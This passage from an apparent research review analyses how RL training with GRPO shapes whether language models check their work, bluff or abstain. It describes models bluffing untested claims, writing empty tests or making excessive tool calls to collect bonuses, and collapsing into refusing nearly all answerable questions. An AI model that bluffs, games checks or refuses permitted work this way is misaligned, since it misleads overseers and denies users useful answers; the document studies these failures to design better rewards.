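A hired expert can work out from the contract alone that checking is worth the effort, and start checking at once. A model in training can't do this, because GRPO compares only the rollouts the model produces. The reward for checking has no effect until some of those rollouts include a check.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly training favours one of two options. Suppose the model takes the first option with probability h, and each group has n rollouts. If the training method subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the rollouts that took the first option receive a total score that averages

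(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward of the first option − average reward of the second).

Take the coding agent with q = 0.9, a test costing 0.05 and a safe payment of 0.7. It earns 0.92 on average by testing and 0.90 by claiming "works" untested, so an expert would always test. In groups of eight, the push towards testing depends on how often the model already tests:

| Chance that a rollout includes the test | Groups with at least one test | Average push towards testing |
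|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.035 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.013 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The push in the last column grows in proportion to the gain from the test, except in the bottom row, where it is zero however large the gain.

This can matter a lot for search agents. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) gave agents a copy of Wikipedia with eight paraphrases of a false answer added for each question. The original source was still there, but an agent usually had to keep searching to find it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found it 7.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone, with a penalty for wrong answers, raised this rate only to 9.4% in a single run. Imitating examples of persistent searches raised the rate to 21.0%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 25.8%.

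Training can also remove a useful behavior that is then hard to recover. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model that could answer a question or refuse, with a penalty for wrong answers. They included enough hard questions that answering everything lost points on average. On the easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, although the model got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer. An expert would have refused only the hard questions. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

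Many training methods also penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but the penalty's pull back towards that behaviour weakens during such a collapse. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor h(1 − h) as the push from the reward, so both vanish as answers become rare. In a single run with a larger model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

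### A sure payment against a risky proof

Bottman and Oblomkov study a model that starts out honest much of the time and is trained with a reward it can also earn by making a claim nobody checks. In their coding task, the model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails. A program tries that input, and the model earns r if the function fails and nothing otherwise. "Correct" earns b on every function, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so the model still earns b when it bluffs by calling a buggy function correct.

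Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work on buggy functions. Trying to prove a bug then earns pr on average, so an expert who knew that the function was buggy would try if pr were greater than b. Honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

GRPO pushes in the same direction within a group. Suppose b = 0.3, r = 0.51 and p = 0.735, so pr is about 0.375 and pr/b is 1.25. If two of eight rollouts bluff, each bluff scores on average 0.056 below the group mean, and each attempted proof 0.019 above it.

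The model's choice here is simpler than the coding agent's. The model gives its verdict before it writes the counterexample, so looking and reporting are a single action, and looking takes no separate effort.

The second task uses logic puzzles that need proofs two or three levels deep. The model says whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. It earns 1 for answering "follows" with a valid proof and b without one. It earns r for answering "doesn't follow" if it correctly lists everything that does follow. A grader could demand proof of both answers here, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward unproved claims to imitate the coding task.

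The third task is school arithmetic, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and "I don't know" earns 0. Adding L to every reward turns this into the same problem, in which "I don't know" earns L for certain and an attempt earns 1 + L with probability p and 0 otherwise. The collapse to look for here is false ignorance rather than false confidence.

Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty as the share of buggy functions that the model calls buggy, with the equivalent measures for puzzles and arithmetic. They count a run as surviving if honesty is at least 60% at the end and as collapsed if it is at most 20%. For two of the seven conditions, they first trained the model on a reward that paid only for valid proofs, which raised p. The table gives the ratios pr/b on either side of the change, with p measured before the main training:

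| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level puzzles, Qwen 3B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after training on proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-level puzzles, Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after training on proofs | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
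| Arithmetic, Qwen 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, so the simple comparison did well for a rule with no fitted constants. But several of these ranges are wide, and most of their endpoints are based on a single run each. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted 30 to 200 steps.

In the arithmetic runs, the trained models also failed to decide problem by problem whether to answer. With a penalty of about 9.4, an expert would answer any problem it had more than a 90% chance of getting right. The models instead said "I don't know" to at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

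### When practice changes the odds

Two of the ranges in the table lie entirely below 1, where bluffing initially earns more. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by the model's improvement during training. Rewarding working counterexamples and proofs makes the model better at producing them, so p rises. If p rises far enough before the model stops attempting them, honesty recovers.

A control tested this by rewarding attempted proofs at random. Each attempt earned r with a probability equal to the original p, whether or not the proof was valid. This "lottery" had the same average reward at the start but gave the model no incentive to improve.

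On the two-level puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs with real checking, but recovered to 68–85% after 160 steps. By then the success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio above 1.06. In the four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or below. Across the nine matched pairs that started with a ratio below 1, honesty survived in five of the runs with real checking, collapsed in two and ended in between in the other two. It collapsed in all nine lottery runs.

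A model could appear to improve by attempting only the puzzles it already solved. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the trained model's attempts with the original model's results on the same puzzles. By the end of the runs at 0.95, the trained model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and its choice of puzzles explained only about one of those points.

They also built a simulation of this race and used it to predict runs they had not yet done. For the three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, it predicted that each run with real checking had a 4–13% chance of surviving for 160 steps. None of the three did. These runs ended 20–47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the three lottery runs.

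An expert who expected to improve might accept lower pay for a while to practise. GRPO gives the model no credit in one group for skills that will raise its reward in later groups, so whether it keeps practising depends partly on chance. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs with real checking survived, although the two looked alike for the first 30 steps.

The collapsed models still contained the information they needed. On the two-level puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the collapsed models. Given one puzzle whose statement followed and one whose statement didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

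### The pull of other tasks

The comparison of pr with b treats buggy functions on their own, but training on correct functions changes the same model. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it also makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's corrected condition for honesty to rise at a given step is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, with κ = g × (W_o × d)/(W_t × b).

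Let h be the chance that the model calls a function buggy. W_t is the sum of h(1 − h) over the buggy functions, and W_o is the same sum over the correct ones, so functions on which the model always gives the same verdict add nothing to either sum. The weighted success rate p̃ uses the same weights. On correct functions, d is the reward for the right verdict minus the reward for "buggy". The factor g measures how far an update on a correct function moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy function.

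For the Qwen coding model, g is 0.89, W_o/W_t is 1.04 and d equals b, so κ is about 0.92. With p̃ converted back to the plain success rate, honesty should rise from the start only if pr/b is above about 2.1. If pr/b is between 1 and 2.1, honesty should first fall, then recover as the model settles on the correct functions and κ shrinks. When pr/b was 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100.

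Bottman and Oblomkov also trained this model on buggy functions alone, which sets κ to zero. At step 10 it called 92% of them buggy, compared with 26% in the mixed run. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy.

The pull also works in the other direction. If proving a bug pays too much, the reward for "buggy" spills over onto correct functions. The measurements put this point at a ratio of about 2.2 for both coding models:

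| Correct functions called correct | Before training | At a ratio of 2 | At a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

Some of this may be a sensible response to uncertainty, since an expert who can't tell whether a function is buggy also has to weigh the two possible errors. Half the functions were buggy, so an expert with no other information would expect b from answering "correct" and pr/2 from answering "buggy", and would switch from "correct" to "buggy" at a ratio of 2. The corrected condition gives the same ratio when g = 1 and the two groups of functions have equal weight. At a ratio of 3, an expert should answer "buggy" whenever they think the chance of a bug is more than one third, and would raise many false alarms.

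This explanation fits the puzzles less well. The model could already tell the two kinds apart, and it started 99% honest on the two-level ones. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, where honesty earned more reward, its honesty still fell to 84–94% before rising to 94–98%.

### The same reward can lead to different results

The order of rewards matters in training, whereas an expert's best response depends only on its current contract. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a generous reward for valid proofs, then cutting it once the improved model's own ratio is above 1.

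They compared two ways of training on the three-level puzzles with a final reward of r = 1.39b. The original model had p = 0.66, which gives a ratio of 0.92. When it was trained on this reward from the start, honesty fell to 4–15% and was no higher than 47% after 160 steps. Another copy was first trained for 200 steps with a reward given only for valid proofs, which raised p to 0.77 and the ratio to 1.07. In three runs from that copy, honesty never fell below 67% at any evaluation and ended at 78–82%. These runs had more training in total, counting the first 200 steps, and all three started from the same copy.

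The generous phase has its full benefit only if it rewards real proofs. On the two-level puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model at a ratio of 3 with real checking and another at the same ratio with the lottery, then cut the reward to r = 1.23b and used real checking for both. The first model stayed 89–99% honest, while the second fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does to the stakes

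In all these runs, the training method subtracted the group's average reward but did not divide by the standard deviation. The basic form of GRPO does both, and the division can cancel the effect of a penalty's size.

Yang and colleagues prove this for search agents in *EchoSpec*. A right answer earns 1, refusing earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. Suppose no rollout in a group of G finds the right answer, m of them refuse and the other G − m are wrong. The average reward is −L(G − m)/G, and the standard deviation is L√(m(G − m))/G. Dividing each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives

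√((G − m)/m) for a refusal and −√(m/(G − m)) for a wrong answer.

L has disappeared. With two refusals and six wrong answers in a group of eight:

| Penalty L | An expert answers if its chance is above | Refusal and wrong answer, average subtracted | Refusal and wrong answer, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.075 and −0.025 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.75 and −0.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |
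| 9 | 90% | +6.75 and −2.25 | +1.73 and −0.58 |

The same cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards. But if a group contains right answers, refusals and wrong answers, the size of the penalty L still matters. With two right answers, two refusals and four wrong ones, a refusal scores −0.43 when L is 0.1 and +0.30 when L is 1.

Yang and colleagues report one measurement of the effect. With a penalty of 0.1 and the division in place, their agent refused to answer 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps, although an expert would refuse only when its chance of being right was below 9%. This shows excessive refusal at a single penalty, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

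Che and colleagues' analysis suggests why the agent refused so much. Once answers become so rare that only one rollout in a group of eight answers, that rollout scores +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. The penalty then acts as if it were 1, so training favours answering only when the chance of being right is above one half. With a penalty of L = 0.1, training therefore discourages answers with a 9% to 50% chance of being right, which the designer meant to encourage. With a penalty above 1, it instead encourages answers that the designer meant to deter.

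He, He and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on Kalai and colleagues' scheme, in which the prompt states a confidence target and the penalty depends on it. With the division, the model refused about equally often at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Under their own method, which omits the division, the model's refusals rose from about 19% at a target of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.

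Removing the division was not enough. He and colleagues also tried multiplying all the rewards by one minus the target, so at a target of 0.9, a right answer earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9. An expert would make the same decisions under either scale. The model again behaved almost identically at every target, because the rewards that should have made it cautious were now small. With the full penalties, it learned to distinguish the targets, but its refusal rate swung sharply during training. Their method starts with the full penalties and gradually scales them down.

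Two other papers point to the same step, dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two variants and concludes that how they treat the standard deviation changes what training optimises, while subtracting the average does not. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that scaling up the pass/fail rewards for selected prompts has no effect if GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, but works if it only subtracts the average.

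### Why the division can discourage a worthwhile check

A check often costs a little on most tasks and gains a lot on a few. The division makes the small losses count as much as the large gains. Suppose the coding agent's programs always work on nine tasks in ten and never work on the tenth. The reward includes a charge of 0.05 for the test, and the safe payment is 0.7. In a group of eight, one rollout tests and the other seven claim "works" without testing:

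| Task | Reward with the test | Reward without it | Test's score, average subtracted | Test's score, also divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program works (90%) | 0.95 | 1 | −0.044 | −2.65 |
| Program is broken (10%) | 0.65 | 0 | +0.569 | +2.65 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.018 | −2.12 |

Running the test raises the average reward, but training with the division makes the agent less likely to run it. If each rollout's program works or fails independently, the average score for a lone test is less extreme but still negative, at about −1.1. These are calculations, not experimental results.

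In the table's example, a penalty for false claims would not help. Raising it from 0 to 9 leaves the test's score at +2.65 on the broken programs. Removing the deduction for testing would help, because testing would then score the same as not testing on the programs that work and higher on those that don't.

The division can also favour the more careful option. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that on the two-level puzzles it would lower the ratio needed for honesty from 1 to about 0.77, because groups in which every proof succeeds by a small margin would count for more. They did not train any models this way.

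### Which remedies need the stakes preserved

Some remedies work as long as one report earns more than another. For example, a small safe reward can encourage an agent to admit a failure it knows about, with or without the division.

Remedies that rely on rare, large losses work only if training preserves the size of those losses. Examples include penalties, confidence targets and Wang's correction for occasional verification, under which a false claim caught in a 5% audit earns −19. Suppose eight rollouts make the same false claim and the grader examines one. The other seven earn 1. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, the caught claim scores −2.65 whether it earned −19 or 0, so the correction no longer makes up for the unexamined claims.

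Proper scoring rules also rely on the size of score differences to reward honest forecasts. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of working, and half the rollouts in a group state 0.9 while the other half state 1. Under the Brier score, the honest forecast scores 0.99 if the program works and 0.19 if it doesn't, while the overconfident one scores 1 or 0. The honest forecast scores 0.01 more on average. But after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the better forecast in each group always scores +1 and the other −1, so the overconfident forecast averages +0.8.

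*AlphaBet* (2026) observed this kind of distortion in forecasting agents. Training with the division made their probabilities too extreme and worsened their Brier and logarithmic scores, but hardly changed their accuracy.

If a designer keeps the stakes, a confidence report can also address the problem of rare actions. Che and colleagues had the model answer every question and report a confidence during training, so neither action could disappear from the rollouts. They applied the cutoff for refusing only after training. They rewarded both right answers and a good Brier score, without dividing by the standard deviation. The small Qwen model went from answering 47% of questions after the cutoff to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, a small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the experiment did not test confidence that a model states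 in words.

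## Can the reward pay for the checking itself?

A developer can log every command, search and test that a model runs during training, whereas an employer rarely sees an expert think. With that log, the developer could make the reward depend on the checking itself. As Whitmeyer and Zhang noted, a principal that can observe the learning can pay for it directly.

Suppose the developer adds a bonus b whenever the log shows that the coding agent ran its test, whatever the agent then reports. The bonus offsets the cost of the test, so the two conditions for testing become

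c − b ≤ (1 − q)(s + L) and c − b ≤ q(1 − s).

Without the bonus, an agent with q = 0.99 and a test costing 0.05 had to face a penalty of about four times what a true claim earns. With b = 0.05, both conditions hold without a penalty for any safe payment between 0 and 1, however reliable the agent is. The agent gets the bonus with every report, so the bonus does not make it honest, but a small safe payment still does.

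### What the log does not show

An agent can also fill the log without learning anything. Suppose it can write a test that always passes, which costs only 0.01 to run. This empty test earns the bonus too, so b drops out of the comparison. The real test beats an empty test followed by a claim of "works" only if

0.05 − 0.01 ≤ (1 − q)(s + L).

At q = 0.99, s + L must again be at least 4. The developer can now see that the agent ran a test, but not whether the test could have found a fault. The coding agent that tested its plugin against a mock client for 19 milliseconds would have earned this bonus.

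Holmström and Milgrom described this problem in 1991. Paying for work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that is hard to measure. In one of their examples, a teacher paid for pupils' test scores has less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task matters enough, a flat wage can be better than a bonus for the measured one.

A bonus for running tests could likewise lead the coding agent to use fewer tokens on reading their output. The log would look better, but the agent might understand less about its program.

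Rewarding an agent for tool calls can lead it to make far too many. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry agent earned a reward for making the tool calls that a question required, with no penalty for extra calls. It made 98% of the required calls, but it averaged 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were enough. About half of them repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of attempts it ran out of calls before giving an answer. Adding a reward for precision, the share of its calls that were required, prevented this. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead penalizes calls beyond a budget based on the number the task needs. Both methods require the trainer to know which calls were needed, or at least how many.

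Small changes in the formula can also produce the opposite problem. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that could use tools to examine images. Its tool score gave full marks to responses with no tool calls, and the model learned never to call a tool. The revised reward gives a bonus for at least one call and lowers the tool score from the second call onwards.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call the general pattern "tool-call hacking". An agent makes the calls that its training rewards, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what they return, so its answer would stay the same even if the search results changed in a meaningful way. Ma and colleagues think that search tools are especially prone to this, because errors in code tend to be visible when it runs. Their reasoning fits programs that crash, but it applies less well to tests that pass because they check nothing.

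### Paying for effort only when the answer is right

One defence is to reward tool use only when the final answer earns credit. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that uses search tools to compare long answers. Choosing appropriate tools adds to the model's reward only if its verdict is correct.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, apply the idea to a web search agent. Another model grades the agent's answer y on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and the agent earns 0.9y. It also earns a bonus for its N tool calls:

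bonus = min(0.005N, 0.15) × 0.9y.

Each call adds a bonus of 0.0045 to the reward for a fully correct answer, up to 0.135 for 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus. The agent loses 0.05 for each repetition the grader detects, which cancels the bonus for about 11 calls.

This condition stops an agent from collecting the bonus on questions it gets wrong, but it also makes the expected bonus largest when the agent is already likely to be right and has the least need to search. If 30 extra calls don't change the answer, they add 0.12 to the expected reward of an agent that is right 90% of the time, but only 0.01 for one that is right 10% of the time. The bonus would also encourage bluffing if the agent could admit ignorance for a fixed payment. If that payment were 0.5, an agent with no bonus should answer when its chance of being right is above 56%. With the bonus, the cutoff after 30 calls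 falls to 48%.

Nong and colleagues' training method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can greatly magnify a small bonus. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question are fully correct, and half make 10 calls while the other half make 20. The attempts with 10 calls earn a reward of 0.945 and those with 20 earn 0.99, but after the division their scores are −1 and +1. The ten extra calls count as much as a correct answer does in a group where half the attempts are right and half are wrong.

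The trained 9-billion-parameter model beat the Qwen model it started from on all three sets of search questions, by 8.7, 3.9 and 2.1 percentage points. The bonus may have had little to do with these gains. Nong and colleagues varied how much text the agent could keep in view and whether it dropped old search results, but kept the bonus the same. The agent that dropped old results averaged 54.9 tool calls in testing, and the one that kept them averaged 29.5. On most questions where the first agent made more than 30 calls, the calls past 30 would have earned it nothing, so something other than the bonus probably kept it searching.

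Experiments with image tools have tested a similar reward. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gave a model an extra 0.1 reward for correct answers in which it had zoomed in on part of the image. For one Qwen model, this increased both the tool calls that corrected mistakes and those that caused them. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a bonus for successful tool use pushed the share of responses using a tool towards 100%, but accuracy improved only slightly.

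### Paying for what the search finds

A trainer who knows the right answer can check whether the agent found it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGHT*, have a search agent summarise the useful evidence after each search. Its answer earns a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its words match the correct answer, plus 0.1 if the agent searched and the score is above zero. If the answer scores zero but the summaries contain the correct answer, the agent earns 0.2:

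| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer after searching | 1.1 |
| Right answer without searching | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, but the summaries contain the right one | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, and the summaries do not contain the right one | 0 |

The payment of 0.2 gives the agent credit for a useful search even when it misreads the result. This payment is harder to earn with empty searches than a payment per call would be. But the agent writes the summaries itself, and on a yes-or-no question, summaries that mention both answers would contain the right one whatever the search found.

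Zhong and colleagues' agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave exactly the right answer to 37.3% of questions, averaged over seven question sets, and made 1.71 searches per question. The strongest comparison method reached 36.0% with 3.10 searches. Removing the 0.2 payment lowered accuracy to 36.45% and searches to 1.50. This suggests the payment for evidence made the agent search a little more and answer slightly better. The rest of the improvement probably comes from other parts of the method, which prompts the agent during training to change direction after an unhelpful search. The ablations don't test the 0.1 bonus.

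### Paying a judge to know when to look

Checks use time and computation, so more checking is not always better. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a judge to decide whether another agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge first sees the agent's actions and latest screenshots. It can give a verdict at once or ask a separate model, the probe, to inspect the computer. For example, if the task was to add notes to every slide, the judge might ask the probe to look for a slide without notes.

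The judge's reward depends on its verdict and on whether it used the probe:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Using the probe costs the judge 0.3 when its verdict is correct but saves it 0.4 when the verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge is right with probability p₀ without the probe and p₁ with it. Its expected rewards are 1.7p₀ − 0.7 and p₁ − 0.3, so it should use the probe when

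p₀ < (p₁ + 0.4)/1.7.

If the probe always reveals the truth, the judge should use it when p₀ is below about 82%. If the judge would be right only 80% of the time after probing, the limit is about 71%.

The schedule also rewards some useless probes. If probing teaches the judge nothing, p₁ equals p₀, and the condition still holds when p₀ is below 57%. A judge with an even chance of being right expects 0.15 without the probe and 0.20 with it, even if it ignores the result, because the smaller penalty insures it against being wrong. The smaller penalty also narrows the gap in reward between a correct and a wrong verdict from 1.7 to 1.0 once the judge has probed, which gives the judge less reason to use the evidence well.

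Even so, training improved the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average agreement with the true outcomes on three benchmarks rose from 69.58% to 74.08%. On the desktop benchmark used for training, agreement rose from 73.73% to 79.41% after the judge imitated a stronger model, and to 82.00% after reinforcement learning. The payments can therefore explain at most the last 2.6 points. Wang and colleagues' ablations vary the training stages, the number of probes allowed and the size of the probe model, but not the payments.

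The judge also seems to have learned what to look for. In 33 cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence, 61.9% of the probe's actions under the trained judge targeted relevant evidence, compared with 47.6% under an untrained GPT-5.4 judge. Wang and colleagues then used the trained judge's verdicts as rewards to train another computer-use agent. The share of tasks this agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, compared with 45.71% when the rewards came from the untrained version of the judge.

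### A bonus that leaves the report alone

In all of these designs, the agent's reward for looking depends on whether its final answer is right. *EchoSpec*, the search agent trained on a Wikipedia full of repeated false claims, removes that dependence. Yang and colleagues first asked why search agents stop searching too soon.

The usual reward is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary training collection, the first passage that states an answer is usually good enough, so further searching rarely changes the reward. Search-R1, an agent trained on exact match, averaged 2.49 searches per question. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of a claim, the average fell to about 1.9, whether the claim was true or false.

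The agents were much better at weighing evidence than at finding it. Yang and colleagues looked at questions that agents had answered correctly before the false claims were added. With eight false claims, agents switched to the false answer 25–34% of the time if they still found the original source and 70–85% of the time if they missed it.

Exact match also removes a model's reason to admit ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues argued. Yang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The model originally abstained 47% of the time, but only 3–14% after 100 steps of training on exact match.

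Their remedy starts with the training material. For each question, they create versions of the collection by duplicating the original source, adding copies of a false or true claim, editing the source to give a different answer, or deleting it. The true and false claims use the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't tell them apart by style and has to find the source.

The reward for reporting is then:

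- 1 for a right answer if the agent has retrieved the original source, or for abstaining when the source has been deleted.
- 0.25 for a right answer without the source.
- 0 for abstaining when the question is answerable.
- −0.1 for anything else.

The agent also receives an acquisition bonus of 0.3 for retrieving the source and up to 0.15 for retrieving the articles that lead to it. One question asks when the man for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered publishing. The article on Flannery leads to William Randolph Hearst, and the article on Hearst gives the year as 1887. The false copies say 1890. The total rewards are:

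| Articles retrieved | Answers 1887 | Abstains | Answers 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Flannery only | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Flannery and Hearst | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Within each row, the bonus is the same whatever the agent reports. If g is the reward for a right answer and p its probability, answering beats abstaining when

pg − 0.1(1 − p) + bonus > bonus, or p > 0.1/(g + 0.1).

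The bonus gives the agent a reason to move down the table by finding more evidence. Once the agent has stopped searching, the bonus cancels out of the comparison between reports, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The trainer can therefore raise the bonus to encourage searching without encouraging bluffs or needless refusals. The lower reward for answering without the source deliberately affects the report. It raises the cutoff for answering from about 9% to 29%, which makes guessing from copies less attractive.

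The difference from the other designs is clearest in what each pays for looking:

| Design | Added if the answer is right | Added if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LexiHorizon, 30 tool calls | +0.135 | 0 |
| SIGHT, a search that finds the answer | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| VeriCUA, using the probe | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| EchoSpec, retrieving all the evidence | +0.45 | +0.45 |

*EchoSpec* can reward an agent even when its answer is wrong without encouraging endless searching, because the bonus depends on what the agent finds. Once the agent has found everything, searching again doesn't increase the bonus.

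The cancellation shows which report earns the highest reward for a given set of passages. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that training will teach the agent to judge its chances correctly. They also had to train without dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so would have distorted the cutoff.

### What the bonus achieved

Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues trained the agent to imitate 3,582 successful searches by a 32-billion-parameter model. That model had received hints naming the articles to look for, but they removed the hints from the examples. With eight false copies present, the original model switched to the false answer on 58.8% of the questions it had otherwise got right. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter agent did so on 28.9%, and its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%.

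The agent was less successful at recognising missing evidence. It abstained on 37.6% of questions whose source had been deleted and 27.8% of those whose source was intact. In a single run, a Llama model trained the same way distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn. All figures in the table except the last column come from tests with eight false copies:

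| Training | Found the source | Right answers | Switched to the false answer | Abstained when the source was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.8% | 16.7% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| No acquisition bonus | 26.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 40.7% |
| No penalty for wrong answers | 28.7% | 19.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% |
| Imitating a 7B model instead, with the bonus | 23.5% | 11.4% | 51.5% | 36.9% |
| Imitating a 7B model instead, no bonus | 20.5% | 9.0% | 56.0% | 43.1% |

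Removing the penalty nearly halved abstention but did not reduce the share of sources found. This fits the idea that the incentive to look and the incentive to report truthfully can be adjusted separately, although the result comes from one run.

The evidence for the bonus is weak. After the agent had imitated the stronger model, removing the bonus made no clear difference. The bonus helped more when the examples came from a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the share of sources found by 3 percentage points, but that comparison uses only two runs with the bonus and three without. The bonus may matter mainly when an agent has not already learned to search persistently, but imitation clearly contributed more than the bonus did.

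Requiring more searches was not enough either. Yang and colleagues prevented Search-R1 from answering until it had made at least three searches:

| Agent | Searches | Found the source | Right answers | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.94 | 13.3% | 6.8% | 69.1% |
| Search-R1, at least three searches | 3.18 | 29.5% | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| *EchoSpec* | 2.81 | 25.8% | 16.7% | 28.9% |

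In the last two rows, the search tool also hid passages that the agent had already seen. The forced agent found the source more often than *EchoSpec* did, but gave fewer right answers. It tended to search for confirmation of the false answer, and it often sided with the copies even after retrieving the source. In those cases, a log would have listed three searches and the right document.

### When nobody knows which evidence matters

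The bonus in *EchoSpec* works only if the trainer already knows which documents settle the question. Yang and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation. They met it by using questions from two research datasets that identify the relevant passages. They also relied on this knowledge for the hints for the imitation examples and the lower reward for unsupported answers. A developer who doesn't know why a program fails can't give an agent this bonus for opening the right log file.

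Without that knowledge, a trainer can still reward an agent for following simple rules about the process. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents on system administration and customer service tasks with rules such as verifying a precondition before acting. Agents rewarded only for results broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Adding a penalty for each violation and a credit for each required step brought violations close to zero, and the agents still completed most of their tasks. Agents that were penalized for violations but not rewarded for results stopped acting.

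The coding agent's developer could similarly penalise any report of "works" without a logged test. But an empty test would satisfy this rule. Li and Shi warn that once the agent has mastered the task, training tends to over-optimise general habits, such as reading a file before changing it. A credit also has no effect on a step the agent never tries, so Li and Shi add a few demonstrations of the required behaviour.

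Ma and colleagues instead test whether the agent uses what it finds. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it relied on. If it calls a result helpful, the trainer degrades the supporting evidence and rewards the agent for becoming less confident that the result helps. An agent that ignores its search results therefore earns less reward, and the trainer doesn't need a list of the right documents. But an agent may respond to the evidence it finds even if it searched in the wrong place.

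For code, the trainer can create cases where the important evidence is known. It could plant a fault in a working program and reward the agent for a test that passes on the original and fails on the altered version. An empty test would get no reward. The developer could then use the trained agent on programs whose faults nobody knows, or examine a random sample of the tests it writes for those programs. This extends *EchoSpec*'s approach, and it would work only if looking for planted faults teaches the agent to look for real ones.

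Yang and colleagues provide some evidence of how well such training carries over. They tested the agent on false claims written by a different model from the one used in training. The share of cases where it found the source fell only slightly, from 27.7% to 24.0%, but the share where it switched to the false answer doubled, from 19.0% to 38.8%. Most of that increase came from questions where it missed the source, so the agent's searching carried over better than its caution after a failed search.

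## Do finished models respond to payoffs stated in their instructions?

After training, a developer can still describe a reward to a model. The coding agent's instructions might state that reporting "works" earns 1 point if true and loses 9 if false, while "not confirmed" earns 0.7. But no training algorithm uses these points to change the model's weights, and the model receives nothing when the task ends. The points can affect its behaviour only as text it reads. A hired expert responds to a contract because payment will follow, but a finished model would have to respond for some other reason, such as having learned to treat a stated score as its goal.

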